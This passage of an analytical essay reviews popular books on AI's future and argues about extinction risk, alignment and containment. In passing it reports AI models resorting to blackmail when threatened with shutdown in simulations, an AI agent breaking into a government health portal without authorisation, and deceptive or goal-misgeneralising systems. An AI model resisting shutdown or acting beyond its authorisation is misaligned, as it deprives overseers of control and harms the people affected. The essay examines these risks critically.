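
This is a good reason to start a conversation about AI with jobs or children, but a weaker reason to leave extinction out of a book. The method ranks messages against one another, so even the lowest-ranked one could persuade some people, and a book has room to explain the risk, while a short message does not. Trippenbach and colleagues want to use everyday concerns to build public demand for rules that would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

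People who hear a longer explanation can change their minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys that organisers gave the audience before and after a Harvard event about Yudkowsky and Soares's book in March 2026. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

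The audience chose to come and was already much more worried than the general public. The surveys also measured people's opinions but not their later actions. So the event supports the reviewer's view that people will engage with the subject, but doesn't show that it galvanised them.

### Kahn's order of priorities

Kahn (2024) thinks it would be wise to put some effort into removing the risk of human extinction from AI, as long as this doesn't distract from AI's more immediate problems or crowd out work on them. In *AI could deliver us a superpowered future*, which summarised *Mastering AI* on the day it came out, he writes that there is a "remote—but not completely nonexistent—chance" that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity's existence.

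He lists many immediate problems that existing AI could cause. Relying on it could weaken people's memory, critical thinking and writing, and make it harder for them to form relationships. Without good design and regulation, it could lower wages, concentrate corporate power, increase fraud and misinformation, and worsen tensions between the United States and China.

Safety writers could accept much of this. People who put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 10% could all agree to "some effort", so the disagreement is over how remote the danger is and how much effort it deserves. Kahn gives no reason in the article for calling it remote. He interviewed Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for the book, and all three signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. They may be wrong, but a reader would want to know why Kahn thinks so.

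His remedies would help with both kinds of danger. The most important is to keep human judgement and empathy central to high-stakes decisions in areas such as policing, war, lending and welfare. That protects people from unfair decisions now and would give a misaligned system less authority to misuse. He also proposes tests of how well people perform with AI's help, and a targeted robot tax to encourage companies to assist workers rather than replace them.

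*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that immediate harms can also make a catastrophe more likely. For example, if AI worsens the rivalry between the United States and China, each has more reason to deploy a powerful system before testing it properly.

Some incidents now illustrate both the nearer problems and the misalignment argument. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal. This was an ordinary breach of a government website, the kind of small catastrophe Mollick has in mind, but it also involved an AI doing something nobody had authorised. Mollick and Kahn published their books two years earlier, when it was easier to treat the two dangers as separate.

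### Godlike tools and old brains

Diamandis and Kotler include extinction in their argument, but they attribute the danger to human foolishness rather than to machines. A Kirkus review of their book quotes their view that people have built tools of "mythic power" but steer them with brains adapted to life on the savanna. The publisher's description includes the line "Intelligence without wisdom leads to extinction."

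In Diamandis and Kotler's book, misaligned AI would most naturally come up in two chapters, "One Billion Times Smarter" and "The Dark Side of Abundance". According to the contents page, they run about twenty pages and more than twenty-five pages respectively. That is enough room to discuss misalignment, but it is unclear whether either chapter does.

When Kotler and Diamandis describe the dark side themselves, they don't mention extinction risk. *Technology Solved Scarcity* lists fractured attention, political polarisation, a mental health crisis, carbon emissions and the fear of mass unemployment. In a 2026 episode of the podcast Into the Impossible, *Godlike AI Is Here! Peter Diamandis Debates Brian Keating*, Diamandis named microplastics, obesity and depression. Both lists were offered as examples and not as complete. The Kirkus reviewer reports that the two acknowledge other people's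 fears of doom but remain optimistic, and complains that they never ask who will control the technology.

Kotler's deeper worry is that people with everything they need will lose their sense of purpose. *Steven Kotler on We Are As Gods* (Danaylov, 2026) describes the book's example, Universe 25, in which the researcher John Calhoun gave mice plenty of food and water and kept predators out. The population boomed, then collapsed. Calhoun saw no logical reason why something similar couldn't happen to humans.

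Danaylov blames the collapse on a lack of challenge and meaning. But Calhoun's pen was about two and a half metres square and held some 2,200 mice at its peak, so crowding is another possible cause. The comparison also presupposes that somebody has solved alignment, because AI could make a society too comfortable only if it kept doing what people want.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out a more general version of the case for working on people. They call it the Argument from Human Frailty:

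1. AI can threaten humanity's existence only in combination with human failings, such as recklessness or poor foresight.
2. People can therefore reduce the danger by reducing those failings.
3. They have other good reasons to do that anyway.
4. So there is little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

Diamandis and Kotler may not accept the last step, but their emphasis on wisdom encourages it. Swoboda and colleagues object that people could work on both. They also think the first step is doubtful, because researchers working separately might each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous together. If that counts as a failing, so does the cause of every technological accident, and the step becomes too empty to help anyone decide what to do. People may have to study the takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter most.

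In *Technology Solved Scarcity*, Kotler recommends curiosity, clearer thinking and cooperation. He cites the joint work of scientists and regulators in many countries on COVID vaccines as evidence that people can cooperate on a large scale, though he admits that the cooperation soon faded. Wiser and more cooperative people would probably test AI more carefully, but they would still have to find out how to give it the goals they intend. The AI in CoinRun learned the wrong goal even though its trainers were not reckless.

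Diamandis did discuss misalignment on the podcast, in connection with films. He said that Claude had resorted to blackmail in 96% of cases when people threatened to shut it down. These cases were simulated. According to Diamandis, Anthropic later traced the behaviour to dystopian stories in the training data, and he concluded that "we were literally training AI to be misaligned". One of his remedies is a competition for hopeful films about the future, which he wants to use both to train AI and to encourage people. Entrants submit a three-minute trailer, and he hopes to fill YouTube with ten thousand positive storylines.

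Better stories might well improve an AI's behaviour. But if films can teach a model to blackmail people when nobody wanted that, Diamandis's example supports the premise that training doesn't determine which goals a system pursues. Hopeful films also wouldn't remove the other reason to resist a shutdown, which is that a system can't finish its task once it is switched off. In Byrnes's version of the coffee robot example, the robot switches off its microphone to avoid a new order, without having learned to do so from a film.

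Earlier in the episode, while speculating about life in the universe, Diamandis called humans "a transient boot disk for intelligence", meaning something that starts the computer and is then no longer needed, and said that biological life would disappear while AI persisted. He also said that people have a responsibility to ensure humanity's survival, so it is hard to know how seriously he meant the boot disk remark. If AI caused biological life to disappear against people's will, safety writers would consider that the catastrophe itself.

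### Does one fear drive out another?

Kahn's warning about distraction is common. Swoboda and colleagues examine four ways in which talk of extinction might take attention from present harms: it might increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate the debate, help companies keep discussion on the future, or lead politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet.

They find little evidence for any of these. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the alarm. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Uuk works at the Future of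 Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, but Newsom's decisions can be checked in the public record.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI threatening humanity's existence. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep them consistent.

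Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows the main effects of the headlines about existential risk. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly how often chance alone would produce an effect that large, after correcting for the number of tests, so lower values mean stronger evidence.

| What people rated | Scale | Experiment | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
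|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | First | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | Third | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
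| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. The only result that suggests distraction came from the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. That result narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and didn't recur in the larger third experiment, so it is probably a fluke. In every group in that third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

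The experiments are limited because people read a few headlines once, whereas a real campaign lasts for years. People could also give both dangers a nine, so they never had to choose between them. When Trippenbach and colleagues did make people choose, respondents usually put jobs and children ahead of extinction. For most of the public, concern about nearer harms seems more likely to crowd out concern about extinction than the other way round.

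Governments and funders may behave differently from survey participants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the question as still contested. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. The review accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against distraction in individuals, but notes that they don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The experiments therefore don't test Kahn's claim if he means research budgets and officials' time.

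In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post, one safety writer welcomes the experiments. The writer complains that Hoes called existential risk "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper, but adds that this makes the finding more credible, because any bias she had would have favoured the opposite result.

Many people already have both kinds of worry. Trippenbach and colleagues report that a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries found 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. If those figures describe the same population, at least 17% worry about both jobs and loss of control. The real share is probably much higher, because people who distrust AI tend to have several reasons. In the 2026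 interviews, people who worried about AI's effect on themselves often also worried about its effect on society, from loneliness and job losses to extinction.

But people also ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Those issues probably draw more attention away from AI's immediate harms than talk of extinction does.

### How much attention does each risk deserve?

Whether discussing extinction risk draws attention away from nearer problems is a separate question from how much attention the risk deserves. Kahn could be right that it merits only some effort, even if discussing it took no attention from nearer problems. If it did take attention from them, that might still be justified.

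Experts don't agree on a single priority. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, who could each choose three of 24 risks as the most worrying for 2025 to 2030. An even spread of choices would have given each risk 12.5%. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems received 21.6%. This supports Kahn's preference for working on many problems at once. But the question covered only five years, so an expert who expected a takeover in 2035 had no reason to choose that risk.

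Priorities should depend on how much good the next bit of effort would do, which can't be judged from the size of a risk alone. Suppose a sum of money could either prevent 100 deaths for certain or pay for research that slightly lowers the chance of extinction. With about 8 billion people alive, lowering that chance by one in ten million would save 800 lives on average, and lowering it by one in a billion would save eight. The two options would save the same number of lives on average if the research lowered the chance by one in 80 million. Anyone who also counts the people who would otherwise never be born would choose the research for an even smaller reduction.

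Mollick is right that the subject is very uncertain, because nobody can measure reductions that small. But the true figure could be above or below one in 80 million, and that uncertainty is no reason to assume it falls on the side that favours the nearer problem.

Some work addresses both nearer problems and extinction risk. Better monitoring of AI agents would protect government health records today and might later catch a system that hides its aims. Kahn could support it as a defence against cybercrime even if he thinks extinction is a remote risk.

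## What do hopeful authors do once they grant the danger?

Kass and *Genesis* both accept that AI could end in disaster but remain hopeful. They make safety a condition of the good future, then devote much of their discussion to that future.

### Kass on misaligned superintelligence

In *The Next Renaissance*, Kass discusses the dangers of AI before its benefits. His second chapter covers the conditions for a renaissance, including alignment. His third covers the costs, beginning with misaligned superintelligence, and his fourth covers the benefits. He feels obliged to tell readers how AI "could (and likely will)" compromise their lives, and he thinks it honest to offer his vision of a brighter future only after some history and "the appropriate disclaimers."

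Late in 2024, he gave a good definition of the danger, nearly all of which a safety writer could accept, in Fast Company's *An ex-OpenAI exec and futurist talks about AI in 2025 and beyond*. Asked about the risks that Hinton and Yudkowsky describe, he said the real risk is that people may not fully appreciate what they are doing, not that a machine wakes up one day and decides to kill everyone. He said people therefore need to make sure the machine cares about its unintended consequences.

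In McKinsey's *Author Talks*, an interview about the finished book, Kass says instead that the difficulty is people's lack of shared values to serve as a "North Star". He still thinks alignment is about whether a machine cares about people's values and the consequences of its actions, but he doesn't think it is hard to achieve. "We've actually proven that we're pretty good at alignment," he says. He argues that an AI aligned with one religion, culture or government is misaligned with another, and that rival AIs could end up competing.

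That problem would remain even if engineers solved the technical one, because a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed one government could be terrible for everyone else. But MIRI's main worry is that developers can't reliably give a system any values at all, and in that case agreeing on the best values would protect nobody.

Kass is right about alignment in one sense, because the chatbots he sold at OpenAI mostly do what their users ask. But Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI late in 2024, wrote that "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today", according to Fortune (2025). Rodriguez introduced a September 2025 interview with Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours by saying that nobody knows how to specify what values future AI minds will have.

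They may not be contradicting Kass, if he means today's models and they mean much more capable ones. But his chapter on costs is about superintelligence, and success with chatbots is weak evidence about that. Eight months after the book came out, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was too deceptive, so his claim now looks optimistic even for ordinary models.

Kass comes closest to discussing inner misalignment when he talks about explainability, which he treats as a separate condition. He told McKinsey that he fears a world where everything works but nobody knows why, because people could one day discover that it was "working for the wrong reasons". The AI in CoinRun is an example of a system that worked for the wrong reasons.

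His remedy is to require models that explain themselves. Yet he had told Fast Company that "there's plenty in a model that cannot be explained", and that expecting perfect explanations is dangerous. He would require explanations only for tasks that need them, such as writing an insurance policy. This rule is workable for insurers, but it doesn't help if a system has a reason to give a false explanation.

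### His forecast and his remedies

Kass doesn't seem to have published a probability for misaligned superintelligence. The closest he comes is a forecast he gave to Jorgenson, in *The Next Renaissance, AI Reality vs Hype, and a Movement of Hope*, a 2026 podcast episode. He described three paths for the next 25 years:

- In the worst, which he gives about a 10% chance, wealth and power concentrate so quickly that the result is class war or civil unrest.
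- In the likeliest, people lose some of their sense of purpose but gain cures for cancer and neurodegenerative diseases.
- In the best, they realise that work needn't be about money, and devote themselves to things like parenthood or painting.

None of Kass's paths involves people losing control of AI. Paul Christiano, who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover in which most humans die at 10% to 20% (Fortune, 2023). The two forecasts may cover different periods, but if Christiano is roughly right, Kass left out a path at least as likely as the worst one he included.

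Kass told Fast Company that he wants to prevent misalignment with international standards for all models and penalties for companies using models that fall short. The proposal is sensible, but it requires a test that a misaligned model would fail, and the premise about testing casts doubt on whether anyone has one. He has also criticized the rules governments have tried. He said that almost nobody working on President Biden's executive order knew much about the subject, and that Europe had passed "really strange policies". He warned that laws on new technology can have "very dangerous consequences that you cannot unwind", which is the same reason safety writers worry about superintelligence.

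In 2026, an interviewer asked Kass about Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for a broad release, and how to stop AI's risks multiplying. Kass replied that the risks won't stop multiplying, according to GRIP's *Zack Kass on today's AI-driven renaissance*. He recommended better defensive technology and harsh punishment, and praised a Florida policy that he said allows up to 25 years in prison for people who use technology to try to steal from the elderly. Long sentences wouldn't deter a misaligned AI, though they may well deter swindlers, who weigh the money against the risk of prison.

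Kass changed the subject in a similar way on the Digital Disruption podcast, in the episode *Ex-OpenAI Lead Zack Kass*. The host asked whether technology could get so far out of people's control that a mistake would have far greater consequences. Kass answered, "frankly, the answer is yes," then began talking about criminals and small groups with powerful tools. He told McKinsey that he worries most about this risk, and that roughly 9% of people are ill-intentioned or antisocial.

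Kass worries most about people who would misuse AI, and they are a serious danger. But someone who wants AI to help make a bioweapon needs an AI that does what he asks. Kass's worry therefore mostly concerns AI that obeys its users, and we learn little from it about what happens if AI doesn't.

Kass's best reason for hope is that "humans are still at the wheel", as he put it on Digital Disruption. He distinguishes what a machine can do from what people want it to do. Countries could have built many more nuclear power stations, for example, and he says people could clone humans but don't. Similar reluctance could keep AI out of dangerous jobs, so a misaligned system would have less power to misuse.

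But people's reluctance can fade for reasons unrelated to safety. Kass told Jorgenson that when people were too frightened to ride the first passenger lifts, the inventor Elisha Otis added an attendant, a mirror and music. By Kass's account the lifts were already safe, but a mirror and music would have been just as reassuring in an unsafe lift. Reluctance also doesn't constrain machines that act without permission, as the OpenAI agent did when it broke into Australia's Medicare portal.

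### The cost that drops out

The later chapters of *The Next Renaissance* cover education, banking, healthcare and work. They depend on somebody solving alignment, which Kass calls a condition. None of their section headings mentions alignment or safety, and neither do the four principles he gives readers at the end: "Go Outside", "Learn How to Learn", "Be Human" and "Lead with Optimism". Headings are limited evidence, since he could return to the subject under any of them.

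His lecture slides are better evidence. For a talk in March 2025, Kass listed five ways AI might "complicate and compromise our lives": idiocracy (people becoming stupider as machines think for them), job displacement, bad acting, identity displacement and dehumanisation. The same five appear in slides from March 2026, after he published the book. The book's chapter on costs covers four of them, and a later chapter covers job displacement. Misaligned superintelligence, which Kass put first in the chapter on costs, is the only cost from that chapter missing from the slides.

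Kass may mention misaligned superintelligence aloud, and business audiences probably ask more about jobs. But in both talks, the slides go from the shorter list of costs to scientific breakthroughs and more free time, then end with the assurance that optimism isn't naive. The Kirkus reviewer of Kass's book also leaves out misaligned superintelligence, while mentioning electricity, water, supply chains and clerical jobs.

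Kass also drops the condition in some sentences. In the introduction, he writes that AI *could* improve education and healthcare if people harness it properly. A few pages later, he writes that AI "will solve the existential problems" that have troubled people for millennia. He adds that it may be "the last technology that humans invent on our own". When I. J. Good made a version of that claim, he included the condition that the machine be docile.

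Kass can reply that he was writing for a different audience. He told Jorgenson that he wrote the book for his mother, a well-educated woman in Santa Barbara, and not for his former colleagues at OpenAI. He treasures a photograph of a Napa book club of retired women who read it. According to GRIP, he tells such people that "you do not need to solve AI" and that they can do good by improving a classroom or a local park. It's fair not to burden these readers with a problem they can't solve, but they are also the least likely to notice when he leaves out a condition.

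### How *Genesis* would give machines human values

Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie are gloomier than Kass. McCluskey's *Book review* reports that they compare people's readiness for AI to the Aztecs' readiness for the conquistadors. They also expect "a security dilemma of existential nature" before the first superintelligence. In a security dilemma, a country arms itself to feel safe, which frightens its rivals into arming too.

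The Aztec comparison shows how badly things can go for people who meet a much stronger power unprepared, but it doesn't explain why a machine would harm anyone. The conquistadors wanted gold and land, and a reader who imagines a machine that is greedy in the same way will find Hawkins's reply about human drives convincing.

The three men say "our first and most necessary task" is to decide whether people will become more like machines or machines more like people. Brain–computer interfaces would make people more like machines. To make machines more like people, the men suggest two ways to give them human values. Machines could follow written rules, such as national and international laws. They could also absorb *doxa*, the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for beliefs so widely shared in a society that nobody needs to state them. A machine would learn these by observing people, much as a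 child learns not to jump a queue.

Using both written rules and observed behaviour makes sense, because rules always leave gaps and unwritten norms could fill some of them. Learning from people's behaviour also avoids reducing human values to a single crude measure, like the share price in Byrnes's example. But this mainly helps a machine find out what people value, which a superintelligence could probably do anyway. The premise about training is about whether the machine would act on that knowledge. People also often behave badly, so a machine that learned only by observing them could pick up their bad habits.

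Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie make their proposal harder to understand when they discuss dignity. They think AI probably can't have dignity, because it isn't born, doesn't die, and has no inclinations or individuality that would make ideas of good and evil its own. They suggest treating AIs philosophically "like literary characters". McCluskey finds this passage confused. They could rightly answer that a machine doesn't need values of its own as long as it behaves well, but they would then need a reason to expect it to keep behaving well once people can no longer correct it.

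McCluskey's main judgement is that the book lends authority to concern about AI but is vague about the reasons for that concern. This vagueness also affects the book's hopeful side, because readers who don't know why a machine might wipe people out can't tell whether laws and doxa would stop it.

He adds that the book often seems to have a "missing mood". The economist Bryan Caplan uses this phrase for a position people hold without the feelings that should go with it. Someone who really thinks everyone might die would normally sound more alarmed.

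He did find one passage clear and new. In it, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie suggest that armies may target people less in future wars, because people won't affect who wins. That is only partly comforting, since people who can't affect the outcome of a war may not be able to stop one either.

### *The Coming Wave* and containment

Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's *The Coming Wave* (2023), which isn't one of the ten books, makes a useful contrast because it is about the condition itself. Suleyman had co-founded the AI company DeepMind and was running Inflection AI when the book came out. He and Bhaskar want "containment", the ability to monitor, limit and, if necessary, shut down a technology at any stage. They apply the idea to synthetic biology as well as AI.

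Alignment concerns a machine's goals, while containment concerns whether people can stop it. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, drew a similar distinction on Clearer Thinking. Parents are aligned with their children, because they try hard to keep them safe, but their children don't control them. Employees can disagree with their boss about everything and still do as the boss says. Containment aims for the kind of control a boss has over employees, so it is supposed to work even when alignment has failed.

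Suleyman and Bhaskar propose ten steps towards containment. The first is a vast programme of technical safety research, and they suggest requiring leading AI companies to devote at least a fifth of their research budgets to safety. Other steps include outside audits, treaties, and buying time by taking advantage of the fact that only a few companies make advanced chips. They also want AI companies to be as open about their failures as airlines are.

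If containment worked, it would answer the premise about irreversibility, because people could shut down a faulty system and repair it. It might well work on the AI agents of 2026, but is less promising against a superintelligence, which would look for ways around its restrictions, as Byrnes argued about Hawkins's safeguards. Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge the danger of creating something more intelligent than people, but worry more about powerful tools spreading to people who will misuse them.

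For much of the book, Suleyman and Bhaskar argue that containment looks impossible, because useful technologies have nearly always spread. They then say that it *must* be possible, because the alternatives are catastrophe or an oppressive surveillance state. But the need for a solution is no evidence that one exists. Europeans badly needed a cure for the plague in 1348, and there was none. Even so, Suleyman and Bhaskar make it clear that the good future depends on containment and that nobody has achieved it.

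Suleyman joined Microsoft in 2024 and now runs its AI division. In November 2025 he announced a team there to build "humanist superintelligence", by which he meant very capable systems that work on problems such as medicine within set limits. He conceded that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how people could contain or align a system designed to keep getting smarter than they are. In December he told Bloomberg that Microsoft would stop developing a system that might escape human control. In early 2026 he argued that containment has to come before alignment, because people can't steer a system they can't control.

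So he is trying to build a form of what he warned about, while still insisting on the condition. His promise to stop is more useful than a disclaimer, because he has said what Microsoft will do if the condition isn't met. Its value depends on whether the company could recognise a runaway system in time.

### When can an author assume the problem is solved?

Kass's reasoning, at its least careful, goes like this:

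1. AI will bring great benefits if people align it.
2. Suppose that they do.
3. AI will bring great benefits.

The first two steps are legitimate. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) openly assumes that people have solved alignment and asks how they would then find meaning in life. The mistake comes in the third step, where the "if" has disappeared. Suppose that the benefits require alignment. Then

P(benefits) = P(alignment) × P(benefits, given alignment).

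An author might convince a reader that AI, if aligned, has a 90% chance of bringing a renaissance. The overall chance is then 45% if the reader thinks alignment has a 50% chance of success, and 81% if the reader thinks it has a 90% chance. Further chapters on schools and hospitals can raise only the reader's estimate that aligned AI would bring a renaissance, not the estimate that alignment will succeed.

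Alignment is also only one of Kass's four conditions. If each had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 41% of the time. The same arithmetic weakens safety writers' detailed stories of takeover. The real chance of meeting all four conditions could be higher, because a society that governs AI well is also more likely to align it.

Safety writers can drop a condition too. Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction covers only superintelligence built with anything like present techniques, and Kraus's review for Lawfare treats the difficulty of alignment as an open question. A writer who says only that AI will kill everyone leaves out both that condition and the uncertainty about how hard alignment is.

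No safety writer seems to have made this criticism of Kass's book in print. McCluskey's remark about the missing mood in *Genesis* comes closest, since it is also about writers who state a danger but don't seem to feel it.

Authors can be optimistic and still treat a good future as conditional. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) asks how people can benefit from powerful technologies while supplying enough safety for civilisation to flourish. He leaves open how to supply that safety. Kass writes that a better future is within reach "provided we choose to shape it", which makes the condition sound like a matter of will. But the misalignment argument is that people might choose a good future and still not know how to build a machine that brings it about.

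Kass's best defence is that every book about the future ignores some possible disaster. Nobody expects someone writing about the cities of 2050 to prevent nuclear war first. He could add that people work harder for safety when they can picture what they stand to gain, and he does call imagining a better world "a moral obligation".

Both points have merit, but the comparison with cities is imperfect. The greater capability that could let AI cure diseases would also make a misaligned AI harder to stop, whereas better cities don't make nuclear war more likely. Readers who take the hopeful chapters as a reason to build AI faster could leave researchers less time to meet the condition those chapters depend on.
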